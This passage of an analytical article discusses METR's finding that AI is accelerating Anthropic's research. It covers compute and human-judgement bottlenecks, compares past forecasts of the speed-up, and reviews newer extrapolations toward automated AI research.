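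METR found no obvious bottleneck, including experiment compute, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This doesn't contradict the researcher, who was describing a limit at the margin. A lab can be short of chips every day and still speed up, as long as it keeps getting more of them. Tadepalli takes the finding to mean that compute won't stop Anthropic because Anthropic can buy it. On that reading, the acceleration would be much more fragile if chips became scarce or a government capped their use. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so it isn't clear whether METR had the same reason.

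It is harder to tell how much senior judgement limits the pace. According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". People were presumably still making most of the large decisions while the pace of progress doubled, so a shortage of judgement evidently didn't limit the gain from faster execution to a few per cent.

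Making experiments easier to run may even have replaced some judgement. Another researcher said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work, and a third credited AI with letting them try many more experiments at once. A researcher who can test ten ideas doesn't need to know in advance which is best. But ten tests use more chips than one, so this approach makes compute scarcer, and it works only for ideas that a small experiment can test.

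### How the forecasts fared

Most forecasters expected a smaller acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. That whole range lies below METR's 95% interval, although the lower estimates from other analyses would make his prediction roughly right. Kwa's simplest calculation from code output gave about 1.5 for overall progress, which is closer to the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for AI alone. The faster scenarios were more accurate, and Mowshowitz puts events several months ahead of AI 2027, which many readers in 2025 had thought extreme.

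If AI is the main cause of the acceleration, Anthropic's own April forecast was among the least accurate. Anthropic's statement implied that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40. Even Cotra, who infers an unusually high uplift, puts it at only a quarter of that.

The January 2025 argument between Ruthenis and Greenblatt is still unresolved. Cotra's estimate would make Greenblatt's tenfold figure for research labour almost exactly right. An uplift of 2.5, with research compute growing to match, would be much closer to the doubling that Ruthenis expected. Whose forecast was better therefore depends on how Anthropic divided its chips over the past year.

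The new forecasts are more dramatic. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extends Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations require AI's contribution to keep growing faster than ideas get harder to find, and they give little indication of whether AI will acquire the judgement that METR found missing. They also assume that nobody slows down on purpose. On 12 September, while METR's team was still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.
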